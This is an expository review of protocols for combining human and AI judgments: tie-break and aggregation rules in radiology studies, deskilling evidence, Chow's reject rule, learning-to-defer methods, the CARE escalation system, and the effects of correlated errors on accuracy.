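The tie-break protocol treats all judges equally and accepts any agreement between the first two. Papale, Lopiano and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Kasparov’s Law Through Human–AI Collaboration in Clinical Diagnosis*, tried rules that change both features. They used 16 radiologists' answers to 18 X-rays and a simulated AI that was right 89% of the time. Cabitza (2026), in *Process over Skill*, describes the task as finding vertebral fractures.

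The paper does not report how many judgments each rule used, so the last column gives the number the rule allows, counting the AI's judgment when the AI is one of the judges.

| Rule | Who judges | Whose answer is final | Judgments per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Two, and a third if they disagree | The majority's | 2 to 3 |
| Accuracy-oriented | Three | If they disagree, the side with the higher average accuracy | 3 |
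| Confidence-oriented | Three | If they disagree, the side with the higher average confidence | 3 |
| Specificity-oriented | A second only if the first says "abnormal", and a third if those two disagree | The side with the better record on healthy patients, weighted by confidence | 1 to 3 |
| Sensitivity-oriented | A second only if the first says "normal", and a third if those two disagree | The side with the better record on sick patients, weighted by confidence | 1 to 3 |
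| Cautious | Two, and a third unless the two agree and are both accurate and confident enough | The side with the higher accuracy, weighted by confidence | 2 to 3 |
| Presumptuous | Two | The more confident judge's if both are accurate enough, otherwise the more accurate judge's | 2 |
| AND rule | A second only if the first says "abnormal" | The last judge's | 1 to 2 |
| OR rule | A second only if the first says "normal" | The last judge's | 1 to 2 |

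The AND and OR rules are the hierarchy and polyarchy of Sah and Stiglitz. The cautious rule most clearly withholds a decision. Even if two judges agree, it requires a third opinion when either of them has a weak record or is unsure. This could catch some of the shared mistakes that the tie-break protocol misses, but it takes more judgments.

The accuracy-oriented, confidence-oriented and presumptuous rules did best, at 91% to 92%, compared with 82% for simple majority. The best results reached 97% for strong readers (those above the median) and 92% for weak ones. Weak readers improved consistently, while strong readers gained little and sometimes did worse under the sensitivity- and specificity-oriented rules.

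Weak readers using the better rules beat strong readers using the worse ones, which Papale and colleagues see as support for Kasparov's law. The law, named after the chess champion Garry Kasparov, holds that a weak human with a machine can beat a strong human with a machine if the weak human follows a better process.

But part of the "better process" may just be handing decisions to the AI. Suppose two readers who are each right 80% of the time see no fracture, and an AI that is right 89% of the time reports one. The accuracy-oriented rule selects the AI's answer because the AI's accuracy is higher than the readers' average. The presumptuous rule also selects the AI's answer whenever the reader's accuracy is below the threshold and lower than the AI's. Weak readers would therefore gain a lot from such rules. The final answer may then be one that no human reached, which gives up the human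 oversight that Berger and colleagues value in the tie-break protocol.

The improvement over the AI alone is also tiny. Of 18 X-rays, an AI with 89% accuracy gets 16 right, and a rule with 92% accuracy gets about half an X-ray more. The study apparently sorted readers into strong and weak using the same X-rays it used to test the rules, so some of the strong readers may just have been lucky on those images.

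The low score for simple majority is harder to explain. If the AI is one of the first two judges, this rule is the same as the tie-break protocol, which scored 89% in the other X-ray study with an AI that was right only 78% of the time. A better AI should have raised that figure. The AI's place in the order of judges may partly explain the low score, but Papale and colleagues do not report it.

*Studying human-AI collaboration protocols* (Cabitza, Campagner and Sconfienza, 2021), the forerunner of this study, compared eight similar rules on 427 knee MRI scans, with the AI as second reader whenever a rule called for one. Simple majority also did well there. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the presumptuous rule, which in that version followed the more confident judge. The AI was about as accurate as the average radiologist, so there was little reason to give it extra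 weight.

More judgments did not always improve accuracy in either study. On the X-rays, the presumptuous rule did about as well with two judgments per case as the other two leading rules did with three. On the MRI scans, including the AI's judgment, majority voting used about 2.3 judgments per case and the specificity-oriented rule used about 1.6. The specificity-oriented rule's accuracy was less than 3 percentage points lower.

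### Deliberate friction

Human-first is one form of friction, which means deliberately making an AI harder to follow without thinking. *Frictional AI in Joint Cognitive Systems* (La Rosa and Beretta, 2025) describes several others. The AI can offer a few possible answers with its confidence in each, or none if the case is too hard. Two AIs can argue for opposite answers. The system can make people wait for the advice or ask for it, or show them similar past cases for each option.

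La Rosa and Beretta warn that delays can do harm when a decision is urgent. Too much friction can also frustrate people, and they may get used to it, in which case it still takes their time without making them think.

A chess experiment described by Knowledge at Wharton gives a reason to accept less immediate benefit from AI help. The AI either suggested a move or signalled that the position deserved attention. Both kinds of help improved the immediate decision, suggestions more so. But on the next moves, which they played without AI, players who had received suggestions made more mistakes and took longer, while those who had received attention signals played better. Scoring only the assisted moves would therefore have favoured suggestions, the worse kind of help for the rest of the game.

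People can sometimes keep their judgments their own without added friction. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians used a language-model agent in two workflows, and their accuracy improved by similar amounts in both. Those who used it throughout the diagnosis agreed with it less than those in the other workflow.

Discussion with colleagues is another slow option. Natali and colleagues (2026) found signs that people rely less on AI when they work in groups, and that talking a case through with peers improves performance more than AI support does. But discussion takes several people's time on every case.

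### Loss of skill

Cabitza and colleagues argue that people who routinely rely on AI may become worse at the task over time, and may then be unable to notice its errors or take over when it fails. They therefore suggest that if two protocols are about equally accurate, a hospital should prefer the one that better protects skill, even if it is slightly less accurate. In the X-ray study, for example, they would lean towards the human-first protocol over tie-breaking.

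For 1,000 X-rays, that choice would take about 610 more human judgments and leave about 10 more errors. In return, the hospital would get a lower risk of skill loss, but the researchers rated that risk qualitatively themselves, and none of the four studies measured it. Human-first also may not deserve the better rating, because nobody in the tie-break protocol sees the AI's answer, so everyone has to practise reading X-rays unaided.

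The best-known evidence that skills can fade comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used AI performed when it was switched off. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* that the data came from four Polish centres between September 2021 and March 2022, and that the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021.

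The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the rate in colonoscopies done without AI fell from 28.4% before AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be quite small or very large.

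The study was observational and compared two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain part of the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower after exposure to AI. The study lasted about seven months, which is too short to show whether the effect grows, stays the same or disappears. Doctors may also have looked less carefully when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

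However, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy.

Even if the Polish result is right, it doesn't show that a slower protocol would have prevented the fall, because the study did not compare AI-first, human-first and tie-break protocols. That comparison is worth making because the tie-break protocol depends heavily on doctors' unaided skill. If the AI is right 85% of the time and errors are uncorrelated, a fall in doctors' accuracy from 80% to 74% would lower the protocol's accuracy from 91.2% to 87.5%. It would also send more cases to the second doctor, because the first would disagree with the AI more often.

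## The case for sending on only the doubtful cases

The tie-break protocol requires querying a human about every case, even when the AI is almost certainly right. Supporters of selective deferral think most of those queries are wasted and would have the AI settle most cases alone.

### Chow's reject rule

The basic rule comes from C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read characters. Chow published on the problem in 1957 and set out an optimal rule for rejecting ambiguous characters in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's model as one that assigns one penalty to an error and another to a rejection, then minimizes the expected total.

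Suppose an error costs L, a review costs c, and the AI has a probability q of being wrong on a particular case. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right. If the AI decides, the expected cost is qL. If the reviewer decides, the cost is c. Passing the case on is therefore cheaper when

qL > c, or q > c/L

If a review costs $20 and an error costs $1,000, then c/L is 2%, and the AI should send on every case where its chance of error is above 2%. If an error costs only $100, the cutoff rises to 20%. When the AI's chances of error are known exactly, no other rule reaches the same error rate while sending on fewer cases. In practice the AI has to estimate these chances, so the rule can lose this advantage.

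Real reviewers also make mistakes. If the reviewer has a probability r of being wrong on the case, passing it on costs c + rL, so it is worthwhile when

qL > c + rL, or q − r > c/L

If the AI has a 10% chance of error on a scan, and a review again costs $20 and an error $1,000, letting the AI decide has an expected cost of $100. Sending the scan to a reviewer who is always right would cost $20, and sending it to one who is wrong 5% of the time would have an expected cost of $20 + $50 = $70, so either is worth asking. With a reviewer who is wrong 9% of the time, the expected cost would be $20 + $90 = $110, so the AI should make the decision even though the reviewer is slightly more accurate.

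### How much selection can save

In the earlier example, the humans are right 80% of the time and the AI is right 85% of the time. Suppose the AI's 150 errors per 1,000 cases are unevenly spread, with a 5% chance of error on 700 cases, 35% on 200 and 45% on the last 100. The humans' accuracy is the same in each group.

| Protocol | Errors per 1,000 cases | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 150 | 0 |
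| One human decides the 300 doubtful cases | 95 | 300 |
| Tie-break protocol on the 300 doubtful cases | 84 | 429 |
| Tie-break protocol on every case | 88 | 1,290 |

Using the tie-break protocol on every case takes more queries and leaves more errors than using it only on the doubtful cases. On the 700 easy cases, it takes 861 queries and leaves 39 errors, while the AI alone would have made 35. The protocol adds errors because the AI is wrong on only 5% of these cases, and two humans who are each wrong 20% of the time will sometimes outvote it when it is right.

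The savings depend on the AI correctly identifying the 300 doubtful cases and on people judging them well. If people were wrong on 35% of the doubtful cases, passing all 300 to one human would leave 140 errors, only 10 fewer than the AI alone. Under the rule for fallible reviewers, the AI would then pass on at most the 100 hardest cases, because the human is no better than the AI on the other 200. Passing on those 100 would leave the same 140 errors with a third of the queries.

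### Learning to defer

A confidence cutoff depends on q but not on r. Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of error on each of two X-rays. One is blurred, and radiologists misread such images 30% of the time. The other shows a type of fracture that the AI has rarely seen but radiologists almost always recognise. A cutoff treats the two X-rays the same way, although only the second is worth passing to a radiologist.

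*Learning to defer* means training a system to take the human's errors into account as well as its own. The system has two parts: a classifier, which answers cases, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the human should answer. Each training example includes the case, the correct answer and the human's answer. In chest X-rays, for instance, three or more radiologists might agree on the correct answer, while the human's answer comes from a single radiologist outside that group. Training tries to minimise

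the AI's errors on the cases it keeps + the human's errors on the cases it passes on

The classifier's errors do not count on cases it passes to a person, so training can focus it on the cases that people handle less well. Training it for overall accuracy first, and only then choosing a cutoff for passing cases on, does not encourage this specialisation.

Madras and colleagues (2018) criticised confidence cutoffs because they don't account for how well the human would do. They instead trained the classifier and the rejector together, counting the human's errors as well as the model's. The number of errors is hard to minimise directly because a small change to a model usually changes none of its answers, so it doesn't show which way to adjust the model. Training therefore uses a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimising it, with enough data and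 a flexible enough model, also leads to the fewest errors.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020) showed that the surrogate used by Madras and colleagues was not consistent and proposed one that was. Their system treats "pass it on" as one more possible answer, alongside "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", and gives each answer a probability. The loss on a training example is

−log P(correct answer) − [1 if the human was right, 0 if not] × log P(pass it on)

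The second term rewards the system for passing a case to the human only when the human got it right. In use, the system chooses whichever of the three answers has the highest probability.

Consistency in this sense is of limited help when the models are simple. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) constructed a task on which a simple classifier and a simple rejector, each dividing the cases with a straight boundary, could together make no errors, but earlier methods failed to find a good pair. They also proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be sure of finding one that does noticeably better than a coin flip, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

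They offered two ways round this. One is an exact method that works on moderately sized problems and can also limit the share of cases that the AI passes on. The other is a new surrogate that works on larger problems and can find a perfect pair when one exists.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* that training both parts together leaves the classifier weakest on the cases it expects to pass on. This becomes a problem if the reviewers are off sick and the AI has to answer those cases itself. Alves and colleagues prefer to train the classifier on every case and estimate the humans' accuracy separately.

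### Which expert to ask, and how many

If each case goes to whoever is most likely to be right, a fraud analyst who is better than all the others and the AI will get every case. Alves and colleagues therefore gave each analyst a workload limit and looked for the assignment of cases with the lowest total cost of errors, weighting missed fraud and false alarms differently. With teams of nine simulated analysts, this cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

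Many methods for training such a system need every expert's answer to every training case. The method of Alves and colleagues needs only one expert's answer per case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that chooses which expert to ask about each training case and the probability of asking at all. It used at most one expert query per case and reached an accuracy comparable to training with all the answers.

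Other methods send the same case to more than one expert. *One-Stage Top-$k$ Learning-to-Defer* (2025) lets a system pass a case to a chosen number of judges, k, where k = 1 is ordinary deferral. In *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), the AI narrows the possible answers to a short list, and a selected group of experts then chooses from it.

*PLACO* (Mallela, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a low-cost group of people for each case by predicting what each person would say. It then asks only those people and combines their answers with the AI's. Suppose the AI gives a 70% chance that a picture shows a dog and a 30% chance that it shows a deer, and a person who is right 90% of the time says it is a deer. The weights are 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 for a dog and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for a deer, so the chance of a deer rises to 79%. This calculation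 assumes that the person and the AI do not tend to make the same mistakes.

PLACO was about as accurate as a method that used everyone's answers to choose the group, and it cost much less. It predicted individual answers correctly only about 25% to 35% of the time, so much of the benefit may come from picking people who are accurate in general. The researchers simulated the people and gave them random costs. Random costs make some excellent judges cheap, which is less likely in a hospital, although Mallela and colleagues consider such costs a worst case.

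It is usually better to decide how many people to ask as the answers come in than to fix the number in advance. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) finds a significant benefit from asking sources one at a time for yes-or-no questions with a target error rate. In the earlier three-human vote, asking the third person only when the first two disagreed cut the queries for 1,000 cases from 3,000 to 2,320 without changing any decision.

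Giving an expert better information is sometimes worth more than adding another person. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) studies systems that choose an expert and also decide whether to buy that expert extra information, such as more details of a suspicious payment. The information is worth buying when it reduces the expected cost of errors by more than its fee. For example, if an error costs $1,000 and the information lowers the expert's chance of error from 20% to 12%, it is worth up to $80. Extra information can also change which expert is the best choice.

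### Experts who get tired or fall behind

A reviewer's accuracy can change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. In the rule for fallible reviewers, r rises as the day goes on, so the AI should send on fewer cases later.

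Mou and colleagues trained a system to do this. They first tested it on a standard image-sorting task, using simulated experts based on the changing accuracy of three real annotators. It was 0.9 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than ordinary learning to defer. The gains were similar with the annotators' real answers, although the smallest was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The system also did better on chest X-rays, but for that test the researchers exaggerated the experts' fatigue to make the methods easier to compare.

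Most of the gain came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes over the day. Without feedback on whether the expert had been right, the system lost at most 0.36 points on the image task. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a timetable that reduces referrals late in a shift, provided the radiologists' accuracy follows a regular pattern.

Sending a case to a human reviewer can also tire them and make them less accurate on later ones. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) account for this fatigue in FALCON, the system they present in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. On one image dataset, their simulated people start at 70% to 90% accuracy, improve briefly as they warm up, and eventually fall to 40% or 50% as they judge more cases. The AI is right 65% of the time. People therefore start out more accurate than the AI but end up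 less accurate, so it makes sense to save them for the cases where they help most.

FALCON works within a set limit on how many cases it passes on to people. It was more accurate than four earlier methods at every level of coverage. But the people in the test were simulated, and their fatigue followed the same kind of curve used in FALCON's training. They also never recovered during a session, whereas real people take breaks.

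Reviewers can fall behind even if they never tire. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) adds a penalty for waiting to Chow's rule. The AI passes a case on when the expected penalty for its own error exceeds the penalty for a review plus the penalty for the delay the case adds for others. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting case. The experts finish a case in 35% of rounds.

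If waiting time were ignored, the AI would send a case to a reviewer when its chance of error was above 25%. Taking waiting time into account raises the cutoff to at least 31%, even when the queue is empty, and the cutoff rises as the queue grows. Hiring another reviewer would lower the cutoff.

An AI that learns while it works has a further problem, because it gets feedback on its answers only for the cases it passes on. If it happens to be right on the first few cases at some confidence level, it may stop passing on cases at that level and never get the evidence that it is often wrong there. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the AI's accuracy until there is enough evidence. This precaution matters when confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. On medical exam questions, one language model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its attempts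 agreed.

A similar gap in feedback affects the choice between experts. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), each consultation has a fee, and the system generally gets no feedback on the experts it did not consult. Detecting that a neglected expert has improved would require paying for a consultation that looks like a bad choice.

### CARE: learning from every human answer

The methods so far treat human time as a cost to keep down, but few of them promise a limit on errors. CARE, which stands for calibrated adaptive rectification and escalation, is an attempt to do both. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Careful Judge*, designed it for yes-or-no decisions. The user chooses the highest acceptable error rate, such as 5%, and CARE tries to stay below it with as few human queries as possible. It handles each case as follows:

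1. The AI gives a probability that the answer is yes, and CARE corrects this probability using earlier human answers.
2. CARE calculates its confidence in the corrected answer. A corrected probability of 90% or 10% both mean 90% confidence, in "yes" and "no" respectively.
3. If the confidence is above a cutoff, the corrected answer is final. If not, a human decides.
4. CARE keeps the human's answer and uses it to improve its corrections and its cutoff.

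The correction relies on the AI making similar mistakes in similar situations. If a driving system misjudges pedestrians at one junction, it will probably do so at others like it. CARE models the difference between the human's and the AI's judgments with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that makes larger adjustments to cases that resemble those already corrected. For example, it can lower the AI's probability of "yes" from 70% to 34%, which changes the answer to "no". A single human answer can then correct many future cases, which an ordinary confidence cutoff cannot do. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies a simpler version of the same choice, in which a system either accepts a penalty for asking an expert or guesses from the expert's earlier answers.

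To set the cutoff, CARE trains several versions of the corrected model, each without some of the human answers, and tests each version on the answers it has not seen. A correct answer scores zero, and a wrong one scores the model's confidence in it, so more confident mistakes score higher. For a 5% limit, CARE sets the cutoff so that, roughly speaking, no more than 2.5% of these tests are mistakes made with confidence above it. The cutoff is higher for cases on which the versions disagree.

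CARE selects the cases that humans judge, often because they are doubtful, so these cases are not typical. It therefore gives more weight to the ones it was less likely to select.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of a wrong final decision at any point in time is no higher than the chosen limit. This holds even if the AI is poor or the correction model is wrong, because a bad model sends more cases to humans. But the limit applies to the average over all cases, so with a 5% limit the error rate can still be higher for one kind of patient or road. The proof also does not fully cover the tested version, which used shortcuts to reduce computation and combined two rules for selecting cases that the theory keeps separate.

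### How many queries CARE saved

In tests on four datasets, CARE used 25% to 81% fewer human queries than the baselines. The table shows results for a 5% error limit. "Cutoff only" sets a confidence cutoff but never corrects the AI. "CARE, fixed" learns from an initial batch of human answers and then stops learning.

| Dataset and task | Cases | Queries, cutoff only | Queries, CARE, fixed | Queries, CARE | Errors, CARE |
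|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan: will a car come close to a collision? | 10,000 | 50.3% | 45.8% | 26.6% | 4.4% |
| HateBench: is a text hateful? | 7,054 | 54.0% | 28.3% | 21.5% | 3.7% |
| iSafetyBench: does a workplace video show a hazard? | 1,100 | 57.1% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 3.8% |
| ASIMOV: should a robot carry out an instruction? | 1,437 | 90.5% | 60.3% | 50.8% | 4.8% |

The query figures are shares of all cases and include the human answers used for training. The HateBench row is for one hate-speech detector, Perspective, which was wrong on 20.9% of texts, so CARE used about 1.25 queries for each error it avoided compared with the AI alone. The ratio can be this low because the corrections remove many errors without any human looking at the case.

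CARE needed less human help as it learned. On nuPlan, it referred 43.8% of the first 1,000 cases to a human and 25.6% of the last 1,000. Over the same period, the error rate of its own answers, before any human stepped in, fell from 13.1% to 8.6%. It referred about half of the cases or slightly more in the two most dangerous groups of driving situations, compared with 10% to 14% in the three easiest.

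CARE also worked with AIs of very different quality. Zhang and colleagues tested it on HateBench with eight detectors, whose error rates ranged from 14.5% to 44.7%. CARE used 49% to 66% fewer queries than the cutoff alone. Its average error rate ranged from 3.7% to 5.3% depending on the detector, so it slightly exceeded the 5% limit for at least one of them.

Some of the savings are smaller than they look. The fixed methods have to ask a human about every case in an initial batch, which was 20% of cases in the nuPlan row. With a 10% batch, fixed CARE queried a human on 38.8% of cases instead of 45.8%, and its error rate was only 3.2%. Full CARE used fewer queries partly because it went closer to the permitted error rate. When fixed CARE was given a looser limit of 7.5%, it had a 5.0% error rate and queried 27.5% of cases, only slightly worse than full CARE's 4.4% and 26.6%. On HateBench,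 the two versions made almost the same number of errors, so the saving of about a quarter in queries is a fairer measure of what continued learning adds.

### A stable stream and a perfect human

CARE's guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that each new case is an independent draw from the same mix as the earlier ones. If a new kind of hate speech appears, or a hospital buys a different scanner, the old human answers may no longer show where the AI goes wrong, and the guarantee no longer applies. The experiments could not test the effect of such changes because the cases were in random order.

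The other assumption is that the human is always right. No one reviewed cases during the experiments. The "human" answers were the datasets' reference labels, and in nuPlan they came from a more realistic driving simulation than the one used as the AI. The nuPlan result therefore shows how many runs of a better simulator CARE can save, but it is weak evidence about human reviewers.

Human mistakes would raise the total error substantially. On nuPlan, CARE sent 26.6% of cases to human reviewers. If they were wrong on a tenth of those, the total error would rise from 4.4% to about 7.0%, well above the 5% limit. On ASIMOV, where CARE sent on half the cases, the same reviewer error rate would bring the total to nearly 10%. CARE would also learn from the wrong answers and could repeat them in similar cases that no human sees, which these estimates leave out.

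## The case for letting the more accurate judge decide alone

Human reviewers are sometimes less accurate than the AI they check, so their reviews can add errors as well as cost. The alternative is to let the more accurate judge decide every case alone.

The strongest evidence for letting the more accurate judge decide alone comes from supporters of the tie-break protocol. Berger and colleagues tested the protocol on six datasets, and in all six the AI alone was more accurate and used no human judgments. This was true even for criminal rearrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than the people. The comparison also favored the protocol, because the researchers set the AI's threshold where the protocol was most accurate.

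The protocol still provides human oversight on these tasks, and an organisation legally required to keep a person involved may have no choice but to use it. If an organisation that is free to choose used the protocol, it would pay for more than one human judgment per case and get less accurate decisions.

Researchers have long known that combining human and AI judgment often gives disappointing results. The usual reference is a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2025) cites it as showing that most studies found no complementarity. The more recent *AutoAnalysis* figures are consistent with this. Much of this research tested AI as an advisor, so poor use of advice could explain the disappointing results. It can't explain them in the six datasets,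 because nobody there saw the AI's answer.

### How shared errors cancel the gain

If errors were uncorrelated, tie-breaking with humans who are right 80% of the time would beat any AI that is right less than about 94% of the time. Correlated errors lower that limit. The formula for Cohen's kappa shows how to measure the correlation:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

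If a human is right 80% of the time and an AI 85%, they would agree by chance on 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 71% of cases. If they actually agree on 78.25%, kappa is (0.7825 − 0.71)/(1 − 0.71) = 0.25.

Kappa here is calculated from whether each judge was right. Calculating it from their answers can give a very different value. Suppose two judges are each right 90% of the time, with uncorrelated errors, and half the cases are positive. Their errors have a kappa of 0, but their answers have a kappa of 0.64 because both judges are usually right.

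The next table shows what happens to 1,000 cases under the tie-break protocol in Berger and colleagues' model. Each human is again 80% accurate and the AI is 85% accurate, so the AI alone would make 150 errors.

| Kappa, first human and AI | Kappa, two humans | Cases both first judges get wrong | Disagreements | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 290 | 88 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 66 | 218 | 132 |
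| 0 | 0.5 | 30 | 290 | 144 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 66 | 218 | 155 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 103 | 145 | 166 |

When errors are uncorrelated, the protocol uses about 21 human judgments for each error it avoids compared with the AI alone. When both kappas are 0.25, it uses nearly 70 per error avoided. In the last two rows, it makes more errors than the AI alone.

The third row shows that correlation between the two humans' errors can remove most of the gain by itself. The first human is wrong and the AI is right in 170 cases. An independent second human would side with the AI in 136 of them, but one who tends to share the first human's mistakes would do so in only 68.

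In five of Berger and colleagues' six datasets, humans resembled each other more than they resembled the AI. The median difference in kappa in those five ranged from 0.09 for deepfakes to 0.70 for one of the forecasting datasets. That similarity favours an AI as the second judge, but it also makes another human a poor choice to settle disputes between a human and an AI. Using the measured accuracies and correlations, the researchers' model correctly predicted that the protocol would do better than the three-human vote and worse than the AI in all six.

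Shared evidence is one source of correlation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When there is no overlap, a second judge can be very valuable. In the paper's example, a disease affects 0.1% of patients, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If only one of them has judged a patient and flags the disease, the patient has a 6.5% chance of having it. If both flag it independently, the chance rises to 83.1%.

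If a doctor and an AI rely on the same X-ray, a second flag is much weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate information. People who ignore this overlap count the same evidence twice, which in Amin and colleagues' model can make them less accurate with AI advice than without it. When overlap is high, the best choice switches directly from the human alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. When overlap is low, advice helps at first, but the AI alone eventually does better unless people also get better at using its advice. These results come from a mathematical model that holds the person's own knowledge fixed, so they don't show how soon the AI alone will do better in any profession.

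### Why no fixed rule can guarantee a gain

Peng and colleagues proved that no sensible rule can safely combine judges' answers, even if each judge knows how reliable their own answers are. They consider yes-or-no cases and rules that base each decision only on the judges' probabilities. These probabilities are calibrated, which means that when a judge gives many cases a 70% chance of "yes", the answer is "yes" in 70% of them.

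A reliable rule is one that is never less accurate than the worst judge, whatever the mix of cases. This is a much lower bar than complementarity, but only rules that essentially always follow the same judge meet it. Majority voting, averaging the probabilities and following the most confident judge all fail to meet it.

A majority can be less accurate than every one of its members. For example, three judges decide five cases. The first judge is wrong on cases 1 and 2, the second on cases 2 and 3, and the third on cases 1 and 3. Each judge is right 60% of the time, but two of them are wrong on each of the first three cases, so the majority is right only 40% of the time. The tie-break protocol would give the same result if one of the three judges were an AI.

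The theorem's one exception is that a rule can overrule its usual judge when another judge is completely certain, because a calibrated judge who is certain is always right. Peng and colleagues compare this to tennis, where officials sometimes leave line calls to a machine that is certain. A confidence of 95% is not enough, because the judge may be much less reliable in the cases where others disagree.

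This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and it doesn't show that combining judgments usually fails. An organisation can still do better by combining them if the judges' errors are independent, or if it has records of who tends to be right when they disagree. Without either, the only safe rule is to follow one judge, obviously the more accurate one.

### Deciding case by case whether to involve a person

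Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, show how to use such records without having to model how people think. Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. The method has three steps:

1. Show people x for many statements and measure how often they classify the statement correctly. Call this V(x).
2. Compare V(x) with the AI's own accuracy, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.
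3. Let the AI decide where its accuracy is higher, and let people decide the rest.

For example, an AI that gives a statement a 90% chance of being true will be right 90% of the time if it answers "true". If people who see that figure are right only 80% of the time, asking them takes time and adds errors.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. It can then predict how well an untested arrangement would work, such as showing people three broad signals instead of exact probabilities.

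Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on statements based on Wikipedia, with GPT-4o as the AI and people recruited online as the fact-checkers. In the first experiment, with 1,501 participants, people did better than the AI only when the AI's probability was between about 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI could only guess, people were right 62% of the time. A second experiment compared five arrangements, which the table shows alongside the AI alone.

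| Who decides | Accuracy | Average human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, with no AI assessment | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, shown the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People, shown one of three AI signals | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI alone | 73.3% | 0 |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its assessment of the statement | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

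The AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help, but leaving the doubtful statements to people was more accurate still. That arrangement sends about 45% of statements to a person and uses roughly 28 human judgments for each error it avoids compared with the AI alone. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing up the work, since showing people the AI's probability for those statements made almost no difference.

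The method predicted that people without AI would be right 67.3% of the time, slightly below the actual 68.9%. This is probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also slightly easier for people, which the method's assumption ignores.

In this experiment, human and AI assessments were only weakly correlated, at 0.13 among the true statements and 0.20 among the false ones. (These are correlations between probabilities, so they are not directly comparable with kappa.) Yet a statistical model that made the best use of both assessments was right only 75.3% of the time, 2 percentage points above the AI alone. People made different mistakes from the AI, but they knew too little for those differences to help much. Calling every statement true would have been right about 65% of the time, not far below what people managed without AI.

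People who saw the AI's probability also gave too much weight to their own opinions. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. In an earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues, by contrast, radiologists judged their own ability well but trusted the AI too little. Experts may therefore need different training from amateurs.

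As AI becomes more accurate, people can add less to its accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, deciding alone, would be right on 86.4% of the statements. People would still be more accurate than the AI on 13.9% of them, but letting people decide those would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points, and avoiding each error would take about 35 human judgments. If people instead decided every statement with the AI's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

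These estimates assume that people would respond to the newer AI's probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024. Some answers may also have been wrongly counted as errors. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer, and the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

### Knowing more without deciding better

A person can know something the AI doesn't without improving the decision. Suppose an AI gives a patient a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a radiologist detects 80% of pneumonias but also wrongly reports pneumonia in 20% of patients without it. If their errors are uncorrelated, a "yes" from the radiologist raises the chance to 31% and a "no" lowers it to about 3%. But if a missed pneumonia and a needless treatment are equally bad, the hospital should treat only if the chance of pneumonia is above 50%, so it shouldn't treat this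 patient whichever answer the radiologist gives.

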